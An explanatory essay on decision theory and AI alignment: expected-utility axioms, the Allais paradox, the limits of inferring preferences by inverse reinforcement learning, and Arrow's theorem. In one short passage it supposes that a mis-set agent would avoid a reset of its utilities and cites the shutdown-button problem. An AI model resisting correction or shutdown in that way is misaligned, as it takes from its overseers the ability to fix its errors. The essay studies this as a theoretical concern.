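# Can an agent that maximises expected utility be aligned with fixed human preferences?

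## Preferences, utility functions and what alignment would mean

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are uncertain what their options will lead to. Its standard account is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in 1944. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called its utility, to every possible outcome, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, and takes the option with the highest total. The theory is now used well beyond economics. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, counts machine learning's reward functions and loss functions among the equivalents of the economist's utility function.

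AI alignment is, roughly, the problem of getting artificial agents to act as people want. Several authors have argued, some with theorems, that an expected-utility maximiser cannot be aligned, because nobody can give it human preferences, teach it those preferences, or make it keep to them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a utility function is and what "aligned" means.

The answer also depends on which kind of decision theory is at issue. Descriptive decision theory concerns how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory concerns how rational agents behave. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley adds a lesser-known branch, constructive decision theory, which concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do. Alignment draws on all three. Whether a person's preferences fit a utility function is a descriptive question,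 whether they should is a normative one, and whether to build a machine with a utility function is a constructive one. The answers can differ. For example, an engineer could build a machine that obeys rules most people break. Naudé suggests that AI systems may resemble the idealised chooser of economic theory more closely than humans do.

### Preferences over lotteries

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another. A person who ranks two options equally is indifferent between them. Decision theorists usually start from the weaker relation "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers A to B if she considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A.

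Most important choices involve risk, so the theory works with lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness faces three possible outcomes: cure, no change, and harm. A treatment that cures with probability 0.7 and harms with probability 0.3 is a lottery. Going without treatment is also a lottery, with "no change" having probability 1.

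People have long disagreed about what preferences are. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences are just patterns in what people choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead take them to be judgements that explain choices. The difference matters for alignment. If a patient ticks the wrong box on a consent form, the crudest version of the economists' view implies that she preferred what she ticked. On the philosophers' view, she made a mistake, and an agent that served her well would not copy it.

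### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people maximise anything. They laid down four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. A patient with complete preferences who compares an operation with a lifelong course of drugs either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But many thoughtful people would have no ranking for the encyclopedia's example, which compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Such a person may have what decision theorists call a preferential gap. She prefers neither option, but she is not indifferent either, since a small improvement to one need not make her prefer it. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness, only that a person could fill in her gaps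 without violating the other conditions.

Transitivity requires, for example, that if the patient considers a cure at least as good as no change, and no change at least as good as harm, she also considers a cure at least as good as harm. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone considers B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, which leaves her with A again but less money.

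Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. For the patient, this means there is some chance of cure, with harm as the alternative, at which she is indifferent between gambling and staying as she is. People who object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

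The last condition, independence, is that the ranking of two lotteries does not change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose the patient prefers the treatment to no treatment, and a coin toss will decide whether her hospital can take her (heads) or must send her elsewhere (tails). Independence then requires her to prefer "the treatment on heads, elsewhere on tails" to "no treatment on heads, elsewhere on tails".

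Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais described an example in the 1950s, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, option L1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while option L2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people choose L2. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. L3 then gives a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and L4 a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and many of the same people choose L3.

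No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Write u for the utility of each sum. Preferring L2 to L1 means that

u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400),

or, after subtracting 0.66 u($2,400) from each side, that 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 gives exactly the reverse inequality. So these people are not maximising the expected utility of money, whatever money is worth to them. Whether they are being irrational is another question, and decision theorists still disagree about it.

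### From axioms to numbers

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that a person's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Someone who violates even one axiom therefore has no such function over those outcomes.

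The patient's choice illustrates the idea of the proof. We assign the worst outcome, harm, a utility of 0 and the best, cure, a utility of 1. By continuity, there is some probability of cure, with harm otherwise, at which she is indifferent between the gamble and no change. If that probability is 0.6, her utility for no change is 0.6. A drug might cure with probability 0.5, do nothing with probability 0.3 and harm with probability 0.2. By independence, we can replace "no change" with the gamble she finds equally good without making the drug better or worse for her. This leaves a gamble between cure and harm, with a total chance of cure of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of cure, which is its expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

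The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change how she ranks her options. With 120 for cure, 80 for no change and 20 for harm, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, which is still higher than 80. Utility is therefore unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, much as temperature is in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This means that her utilities cannot be compared with another patient's to tell which of them values a cure more.

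The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* distinguishes two ways of reading expected utility theory. One can take utilities as basic and derive preferences from them, or the reverse. The theorem fits the second reading most naturally. On that reading, "she maximises expected utility" describes a pattern in how a person ranks her options, and she need not consult a utility function or calculate anything.

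### Why the order is not enough

With these numbers the patient accepts the treatment, because its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, while the utility of no change is 0.6.

Now suppose an artificial agent decides on her behalf. Like her, it ranks cure above no change and no change above harm, and it assigns the same probabilities. But it puts no change at 0.75, so it compares 0.7 with 0.75 and declines. On her scale, this leaves her 0.1 worse off than accepting would have. Decision theorists call this loss regret.

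So an agent can rank every outcome exactly as she does and still choose against her preferences. Even a simple change to her utilities can cause this. Their square roots are 1, about 0.77 and 0, which keep the same order, but an agent that used them would also turn the treatment down. The order would be enough if the choice involved no risk, but under risk the agent also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility.

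For treatments that either cure or harm, though, the patient and the agent disagree only when the chance of cure is between 0.6 and 0.75, where the patient accepts and the agent declines. Both accept a treatment that works nine times in ten and decline one that works half the time.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

So far the probabilities have come with the lotteries, as they do in roulette, but usually nobody supplies them. To handle such cases, the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries in 1954 with acts, each of which leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. For example, walking without an umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a wet one if it rains. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, some of them similar to the four above, then there is a utility function and a single probability function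 such that she ranks acts by expected utility.

Preferences can reveal beliefs, as they do in betting. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage generalised this to all events, but his theorem requires preferences over a very large set of acts, many of them absurd. One such act gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about such acts.

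In Savage's version, an agent meant to serve the patient must get the probabilities right as well as her utilities. An agent that knew her utilities exactly but thought the treatment works only half the time would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and decline it.

### What "aligned" means

Writers on AI use "alignment" in several senses. For Naudé, systems are aligned when they do what they are supposed to do and cause no harm, and value-aligned when they share human values. For Thornley, alignment means creating agents that always do what we want. We can make Thornley's sense precise enough for proofs by defining an agent as aligned with a person if it always chooses an option to which she prefers no other available option.

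This definition concerns choices, so an agent with no inner values could be aligned in this sense if it always chose correctly. The definition also applies to people with preferential gaps. If the patient ranks neither of two drugs above the other, an aligned agent may pick either. Whether an agent is aligned does not depend on whether what the patient wants is wise or good.

Under this definition, aligning an expected-utility maximiser with one person is easy in principle. If her preferences are fixed and satisfy the axioms, she has a utility function and probabilities to go with it. An agent that uses the same utility function and probabilities, and always takes an option with the highest expected utility, is aligned with her by construction. It would never choose one option when she preferred another, because the option she preferred would have a higher expected utility for both of them.

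When a machine knows more than the person it serves, following her preferences does not require it to use her ignorant guesses. Good proved in a 1967 paper, which the encyclopedia discusses, that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. If a free scan could show that the treatment is unlikely to work, the patient's own preferences favour a policy of looking first. So the agent should use the probabilities she would have after seeing what it has seen.

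The uniqueness part of the theorem gives a partial converse. Suppose the agent shares her probabilities, she is not indifferent between all outcomes, and its utilities differ from hers by more than a positive scale factor and a constant. Then there is some pair of lotteries from which it can choose the one she likes less. The agent may never face such a pair. For example, if every treatment on offer fell outside the range from 0.6 to 0.75, the agent with the wrong number would never choose against her preferences.

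This possibility result is close to trivial, and it leaves open how to find the patient's numbers and get them into a machine. But it refutes the unqualified claim that an expected-utility maximiser cannot be aligned with fixed human preferences. Any argument for impossibility therefore needs further assumptions.

### Why "it maximises some utility function" is nearly empty

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out almost nothing unless we specify what the utility is assigned to. So maximisation alone doesn't supply the missing premise, because it doesn't imply that an agent is single-minded and therefore dangerous.

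Any policy, meaning a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, an agent might accept every treatment offered on a Tuesday and decline all others. We can define a utility function over whole histories of behaviour that assigns 1 if the agent followed this rule at every step and 0 otherwise. Following the rule guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so the agent maximises expected utility. The same construction works for an agent that always declines treatment and for one that does exactly what the patient wants.

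Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Katja Grace makes this point in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) and credits it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A related AI Impacts page, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also counts as maximising some utility function.

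Philosophers face the same difficulty with the Allais choices. Describing the outcomes more finely removes the contradiction, because "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" then counts as a different and worse outcome than "nothing". But if this move is always allowed, no preference can violate the axioms, and expected utility theory becomes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "effectively vacuous or impotent as a standard of rationality". Some theorists respond by limiting which differences between outcomes may count. Others accept the result and use the theory to organise what an agent believes and desires, rather than to judge whether the agent is rational.

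Limits of this kind let the theory rule out some behaviour. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that cares only about the state of the world at one final moment. If the agent steers to final state A from one starting point when it could have reached B, and to B from another when it could have reached A, it can be maximising expected utility only if it values A and B equally.

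Grace thinks that the empty cases are unlikely to arise in practice. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and if they become more consistent they will probably end up as shrewder versions of what they were. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about how such systems develop, and it does not follow from the axioms. (Whether capable agents must obey the axioms in the first place is a separate dispute.)

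Even a perfectly aligned agent maximises some utility function, so an argument that goes from "the agent maximises some utility function" to "so it is misaligned" cannot be valid as it stands. Alignment depends on which function the agent maximises. Some utility function over histories will always fit everything the patient has ever done, including ticking the wrong box on the consent form. An agent that maximised that function would repeat her mistakes, which is not what she wants.

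### What an impossibility claim has to add

One possible additional premise is that the target has no utility function. The Allais choosers have no utility function over sums of money, and a patient with a preferential gap has none over her treatments. If the target is what humanity wants, there is more reason to doubt that it has a utility function, because people disagree. Thornley assumes for convenience that all humans want the same things, but acknowledges that this is false.

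Even if the function exists, it may be impossible to learn. Seeing the patient accept a 0.7 chance of cure shows only that her utility for no change is 0.7 or less, and that inference assumes she chose what she preferred.

Even if the agent can learn her utilities only roughly, the result need not be disastrous. In the example, an error of 0.15 on one outcome leaves her 0.1 worse off. An argument that rough learning makes alignment impossible has to show that small errors lead to large losses when an agent has many more options to search through.

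It may also be wrong to assume that human preferences are fixed. If, after a year of living with her illness, the patient comes to assign a utility of 0.8 to no change, an agent that still uses 0.6 will accept treatments she would now refuse. Thornley worries about agents that keep acting on our old preferences after we have acquired new ones.

That would matter less if people could always correct the agent, but the agent may resist. Suppose somebody proposes to reset the mistaken agent from 0.75 to 0.6. It would then accept the treatment, which by its present numbers is worth 0.05 less than declining, so by those numbers it does better to avoid the reset. Thornley develops a similar worry in his theorems about shutdown buttons. The worry applies only where alignment has already failed in some way because, as he notes, an agent that always did what we want would shut down whenever we wanted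 it to.

Even if an aligned agent existed, people might not be able to tell that it was aligned. If we test the agent that has the patient's numbers and the agent that has 0.75 on a thousand treatments that cure either more than three quarters of the time or less than half, their answers will match on every one.

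## Learning one person's utility function from behaviour

An agent that had the patient's utilities and probabilities would be aligned with her, but somebody has to find out her utilities. If she satisfies the four axioms and always chooses what she prefers, a short series of questions is enough.

### The standard gamble

The agent asks her to choose between no change and a gamble that cures her with some probability and harms her otherwise. It varies the probability until she is indifferent. That probability, 0.6 for this patient, is her utility for no change on the scale where harm is 0 and cure is 1. Health economists call this procedure the standard gamble.

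The agent can work out the number from her choices, so she does not have to name it. If the agent offers a 0.5 chance of cure and she declines, her utility for no change must be above 0.5. If she then accepts 0.75 and 0.625 but declines 0.5625, her utility is between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than 0.001. Every further outcome between harm and cure needs its own ten questions, which is tedious but feasible.

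The method works only if her choices reflect her preferences. Imagine a second patient whose utility for no change is 0.5 but who treats every chance of cure as 0.1 lower than it is. She is also indifferent at 0.6 and answers every question as the first patient does. But a treatment that cures with probability 0.55 is worse than no change for the first patient and better for the second. An agent that knew only their answers would have to treat them alike, so it would choose wrongly for one of them.

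### Inferring rewards from what people do

People mostly act step by step rather than answer questions about gambles, and what they do now affects what they can do later. To model this behaviour, computer scientists replace the utility function with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. They model a rational person as maximising the expected sum of these numbers. They usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step.

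Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and tries to work out which reward function she is maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. Economists separately developed much the same methods, under the name "dynamic discrete choice", to predict how people would respond to new taxes and other government policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they use similar mathematics and share the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

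The methods have still been useful. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Ambiguity when the person is rational

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever a person does. Many other reward functions can also fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They suggested choosing one that separates the observed policy as much as possible from worse policies. This is a rule of thumb, and the person's real rewards may not follow it.

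Moving rewards from one step to another can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a woman can drink juice now, which is worth 5 to her, or boil a kettle now and drink tea one step later, which is worth 10. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the tea is worth 9 to her now, and she boils the kettle. If she instead got 9 from boiling the kettle and nothing from the tea, the total would still be 9 and she would make the same choice, so an observer cannot tell from her behaviour which of the two she values.

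The general recipe, called potential shaping, is to pick any number Φ(s) for each state s and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, except for the starting state's, which is the same whatever she does. In the example, Φ is 10 when the kettle has boiled and 0 otherwise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for a standard model of slightly noisy choice, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a shift of this kind. Statisticians can get a single answer by adding a convention. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fixes the average reward in each state. But the convention does not come from the person's behaviour.

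Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because neither potential shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes how policies rank. It becomes a problem when two reward functions agree in the setting where the agent watched the person but disagree elsewhere. Suppose a vending machine gives tea half the time and coffee half the time. Pressing the button is worth 5 to the person whether they value tea at 10 and coffee at 0 or the reverse. But on a new machine that gives tea nine times in ten, pressing the button is worth 9 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study how to carry behaviour over to new settings in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

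An observer who sees the woman choose between the two machines can settle the matter. More generally, watching a rational person in enough different environments removes most of the harmful ambiguity. The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model with a reward function learned from people's comparisons of its answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and only for the range of answers that people compared.

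### Planners and rewards

All this assumes that the person is rational, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and find a much worse ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her policy π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows π completely, so it can already predict what she would do in any state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

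Their Theorem 1 shows that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof is that a planner can return π whatever its input. So an observer who assumes nothing about planners can't learn anything about what a person wants, even from complete knowledge of what she does.

Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee every morning and always chooses tea. Three readings of her behaviour correspond to the three "degenerate" pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy.

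| Reading | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Chooses tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Treating her behaviour as rational seems obviously right in this example. It is less attractive when applied to her whole life, because the inferred utility function then rewards everything she does, including ticking the wrong box on a consent form.

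Even if the woman says that she likes tea, we can't be sure that she does, because speaking is also behaviour. Someone who preferred coffee but reliably acted against her own preferences would say the same thing. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's reports about what they value also change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

### How bad the worst case is

An agent that cannot rule out any reward function has no cautious policy that does tolerably well on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment.

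The proof starts from the reward function R and the bad policy that together produce the largest possible regret, M. Under R, the best policy beats the bad one by M, so any other policy must either fall short of the best by at least M/2 or beat the bad one by at least M/2. In the first case, its regret under R is at least M/2. In the second, reversing the sign of every reward makes the bad policy beat it by at least M/2, so its regret under −R is at least M/2.

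Suppose an agent must serve the woman either tea or coffee, once. Its largest possible regret is 2, when it serves a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the agent simply serves tea, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and by the theorem it cannot guarantee less.

This bounds the worst case, which most people would not think likely. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that she values tea at 1 and coffee at −1, rather than the reverse, serving tea has an expected regret of only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. But the agent can't have got the 95 per cent from her behaviour alone, since it already knew everything she would do and both hypotheses fit that equally well.

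### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim in their paper is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, would not rule out the anti-rational reading of the tea drinker, even though that reading looks contrived.

They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that generates a woman's behaviour is a million bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour. But the degenerate pairs take only a few more lines than that program. The rational reading, for example, adds one instruction that gives a reward of 1 for doing what the program outputs and another that chooses the action with the highest reward.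 So the degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum length.

The true pair, they argue, is probably longer, because it has to separate her mistakes from her aims. In experiments they cite, the amount people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers. A true account of a buyer would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair that treats all her behaviour as optimal leaves this out.

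There is also a pair that simplicity has little chance of excluding. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) while reversing everything the person wants. It costs only two minus signs. An agent that maximised −R on her behalf would seek out whatever she most wanted to avoid.

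Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring only the reward function to be simple allows the indifferent reading, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple allows the rational reading. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that mixtures of them would still meet this requirement.

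### How much of this is proved

Theorem 1 and the regret bound are proven, but the argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the language. A programmer could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a planner are short to write. That limit seems fair, but deciding which languages are reasonable is an open problem.

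The claim that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones is presented as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The claim requires the true pair to be more complicated than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Showing that human preferences and biases are complicated isn't enough, because human behaviour is complicated too. If people have something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program might contain them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they add lines to it.

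A similar argument would seem to undermine Occam's razor in physics. One could always describe the history of the universe as an empty starting point plus a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that physicists can't discover laws. Physicists, though, can test a law by its predictions, whereas the rival accounts of the tea drinker make the same predictions and differ only about what would be good for her. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict people better.

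This objection does not rule out the negated pair. Even if the true pair were the shortest of all, the negated pair would be only a few symbols longer. The formalism also doesn't identify either one as the original, because negating the negated pair gives back the true one. So simplicity alone gives little reason to choose between the two.

### Assumptions about how people err

To exclude the negated pair, we have to assume something about people, for example that they usually get what they want when a choice is simple, familiar and easy to reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation cannot establish them. People must also rely on such assumptions to judge what others want and where they go wrong, because they observe only behaviour and the same theorem applies to them. They make these judgements routinely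 and often agree with one another.

An agent can learn a lot from behaviour by making modest assumptions. If it assumes that the pessimistic patient treats all probabilities alike, it can watch her bet small sums on coin tosses, find that she bets as if every chance were 0.1 lower than it is, and correct her answer from 0.6 to 0.5. But it also has to assume that her caution about coins is an error rather than a dislike of gambling.

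Observing how the person reasons might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. In this situation the two motives assign exactly opposite rewards, but both lead her to call. Her reasoning would distinguish them, since she judges who is likely to win either from the cards or from Bob's manner. An observer would still have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

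Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational. In the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee to someone and β is 1, she chooses tea about 73 per cent of the time. An agent that sees how often she "mistakenly" chooses coffee can infer how strongly she prefers tea.

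Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person always chooses optimally and knows things the observer does not. On that view, she really does want coffee on 27 per cent of mornings. The two interpretations share the same data and equations but lead to different actions. A helper who thinks those mornings are mistakes should always serve tea, while one who thinks she had her reasons should ask her first.

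### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No simple model of human error is exactly right, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy in the model affects what the agent learns. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the agent models her that way, it learns a reward function at distance 0 from hers, even if it has the wrong β. An agent that assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 1 will think tea is worth 0.5 more than coffee rather than 1 more, which changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking of policies.

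Errors about her discount factor, or about the probabilities of each action's results, are more serious. If the agent makes either error, however small, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible.

In the kettle example, suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.89 but the agent assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her behaviour at 0.9 gives −900 for boiling the kettle and 1,010 for drinking the tea, since −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, which is more than the 5 she gets from juice. At 0.89 the total is −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1, which is less than 5. An agent that learned these rewards and later planned with her real discount factor would give her juice.

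Nobody cares about kettles as much as this example requires, and excluding such extreme rewards in advance would block it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but it is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

They also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can produce an error close to the maximum. A Boltzmann-rational woman who chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time prefers tea, and one who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time prefers coffee. It would take a great many mornings to tell them apart. Their reward functions are at distance 1, because the scale ignores how strong a preference is. But both women are nearly indifferent, so an agent that confused them would do little harm. The theorems show that certain guarantees are unavailable, and they leave open how large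 the errors would be in practice. (How much damage a slightly wrong utility function can do is a further question.)

Skalse and Abate's warning applies mainly to learning what people want. An agent that only has to reproduce people's behaviour in familiar conditions can work with a wrong reward function, as long as that function leads to the right actions. Route planners are largely agents of this kind.

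### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she has not yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person and tries to infer her rewards. These rewards are fixed, but she discovers them only by trying things.

In one version, the only assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner: her average loss per step, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that whatever she chose last time is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total loss (her "regret") over 10,000 mornings is at most 100, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per morning.

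But the observer cannot learn how much she likes the other options. Suppose she drinks tea every morning from the start. She has no regret whether tea is worth 1 and every other drink 0, or all drinks are equally good. No algorithm can distinguish these cases, so the observer can't tell whether she would mind if the tea ran out. For every algorithm, there is therefore some learner whose rewards it never estimates accurately.

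In the other version she is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimates, and the estimates approach her true rewards. She therefore keeps choosing worse options sometimes, and the observer can recover every option's reward by counting how often she chooses each one. If her estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error goes to zero, although the bound is weak for options she rarely tries. The method also requires the observer to know β and to fix the sum of the rewards by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open, as a conjecture, whether an observer of such a learner can also match her choice probabilities with a good bound on the error.

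These results show roughly how much a normative assumption lets us learn about a person's utility function. We can learn her favourite option by assuming that she eventually does what is best for her, and nearly the whole function by assuming that her mistakes become rarer as they become more serious. The second assumption is stronger but less realistic, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality does not capture the bounded rationality of real people.

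### The gap between choice and preference

None of these arguments depends on how the agent makes decisions. The regret bound holds for any policy, whether or not it came from maximising expected utility. An agent that followed a list of rules and had no utility function would still have to decide whether to give the pessimistic patient a treatment that works 55 per cent of the time. It could avoid deciding by copying her, but then it would decline the treatment and leave her worse off.

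The arguments also apply when preferences are fixed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the person has one reward function throughout, and the observer knows everything she would ever do. The difficulty is inferring her preferences from her choices, and any agent that has only her behaviour to learn from faces it.

An expected-utility maximiser can at least act systematically on partial knowledge. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the patient judges probabilities correctly, so that her utility for no change is 0.6, and a 30 per cent chance that she is a pessimist whose utility for no change is 0.5. The expected utility of no change is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so the agent declines the treatment, whose expected utility is 0.55. If it thought the two possibilities equally likely, it would be indifferent between treatment and no change, and it might do better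 to ask her doctor whether she tends to expect the worst.

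## Combining many people's preferences

An agent that knew exactly what everybody wanted would still have to decide what to do when people want different things. Suppose a town can afford one new building, and Ann wants a clinic while Ben wants a library. Whichever the agent builds, either Ann or Ben would have preferred the other building, so the agent cannot be aligned with both of them. To serve the whole town, it needs a single ranking of the options, and somebody has to decide how to derive that ranking from the residents' preferences. Social choice theory studies the possible rules for doing so.

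### Arrow's theorem

With three options, the obvious method of following the majority can produce a cycle, in which each option loses a majority vote to another. Suppose there is a third resident, Cleo, and a third option, a park.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Ben | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Cleo | Park | Clinic | Library |

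Ann and Cleo prefer the clinic to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the park, and Ben and Cleo prefer the park to the clinic. Majority preference therefore violates transitivity, a pattern social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the agent builds, two of the three residents would rather have something else.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, lists his four conditions:

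- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all four.

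A standard proof also uses the cycle. Call a set of people decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all of them do. Suppose Ann and Ben together are decisive and everyone's rankings are as in the table. Both prefer the library to the park, so the group does too. If the group also prefers the clinic to the park, Ann gets her way against both of the others. If it doesn't, it considers the park at least as good as the clinic, so by transitivity it prefers the library to the clinic, and Ben gets his way against both of the others. By independence, whichever of them gets their way would still do so on the same two options whatever anyone thought of the third, and a further short argument extends this to every pair. So either Ann or Ben is a dictator. In a larger town, the argument starts with all the residents, who are decisive by Pareto efficiency, and is repeated to shrink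 the decisive set until it contains one person.

Voting rules in use usually break independence. With three options, for example, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third. Suppose three of five residents rank the options clinic, library, park, and the other two rank them library, park, clinic. The library wins with 7 points to the clinic's 6. If those two residents then move the clinic up to second place, it gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the clinic is better than the library.

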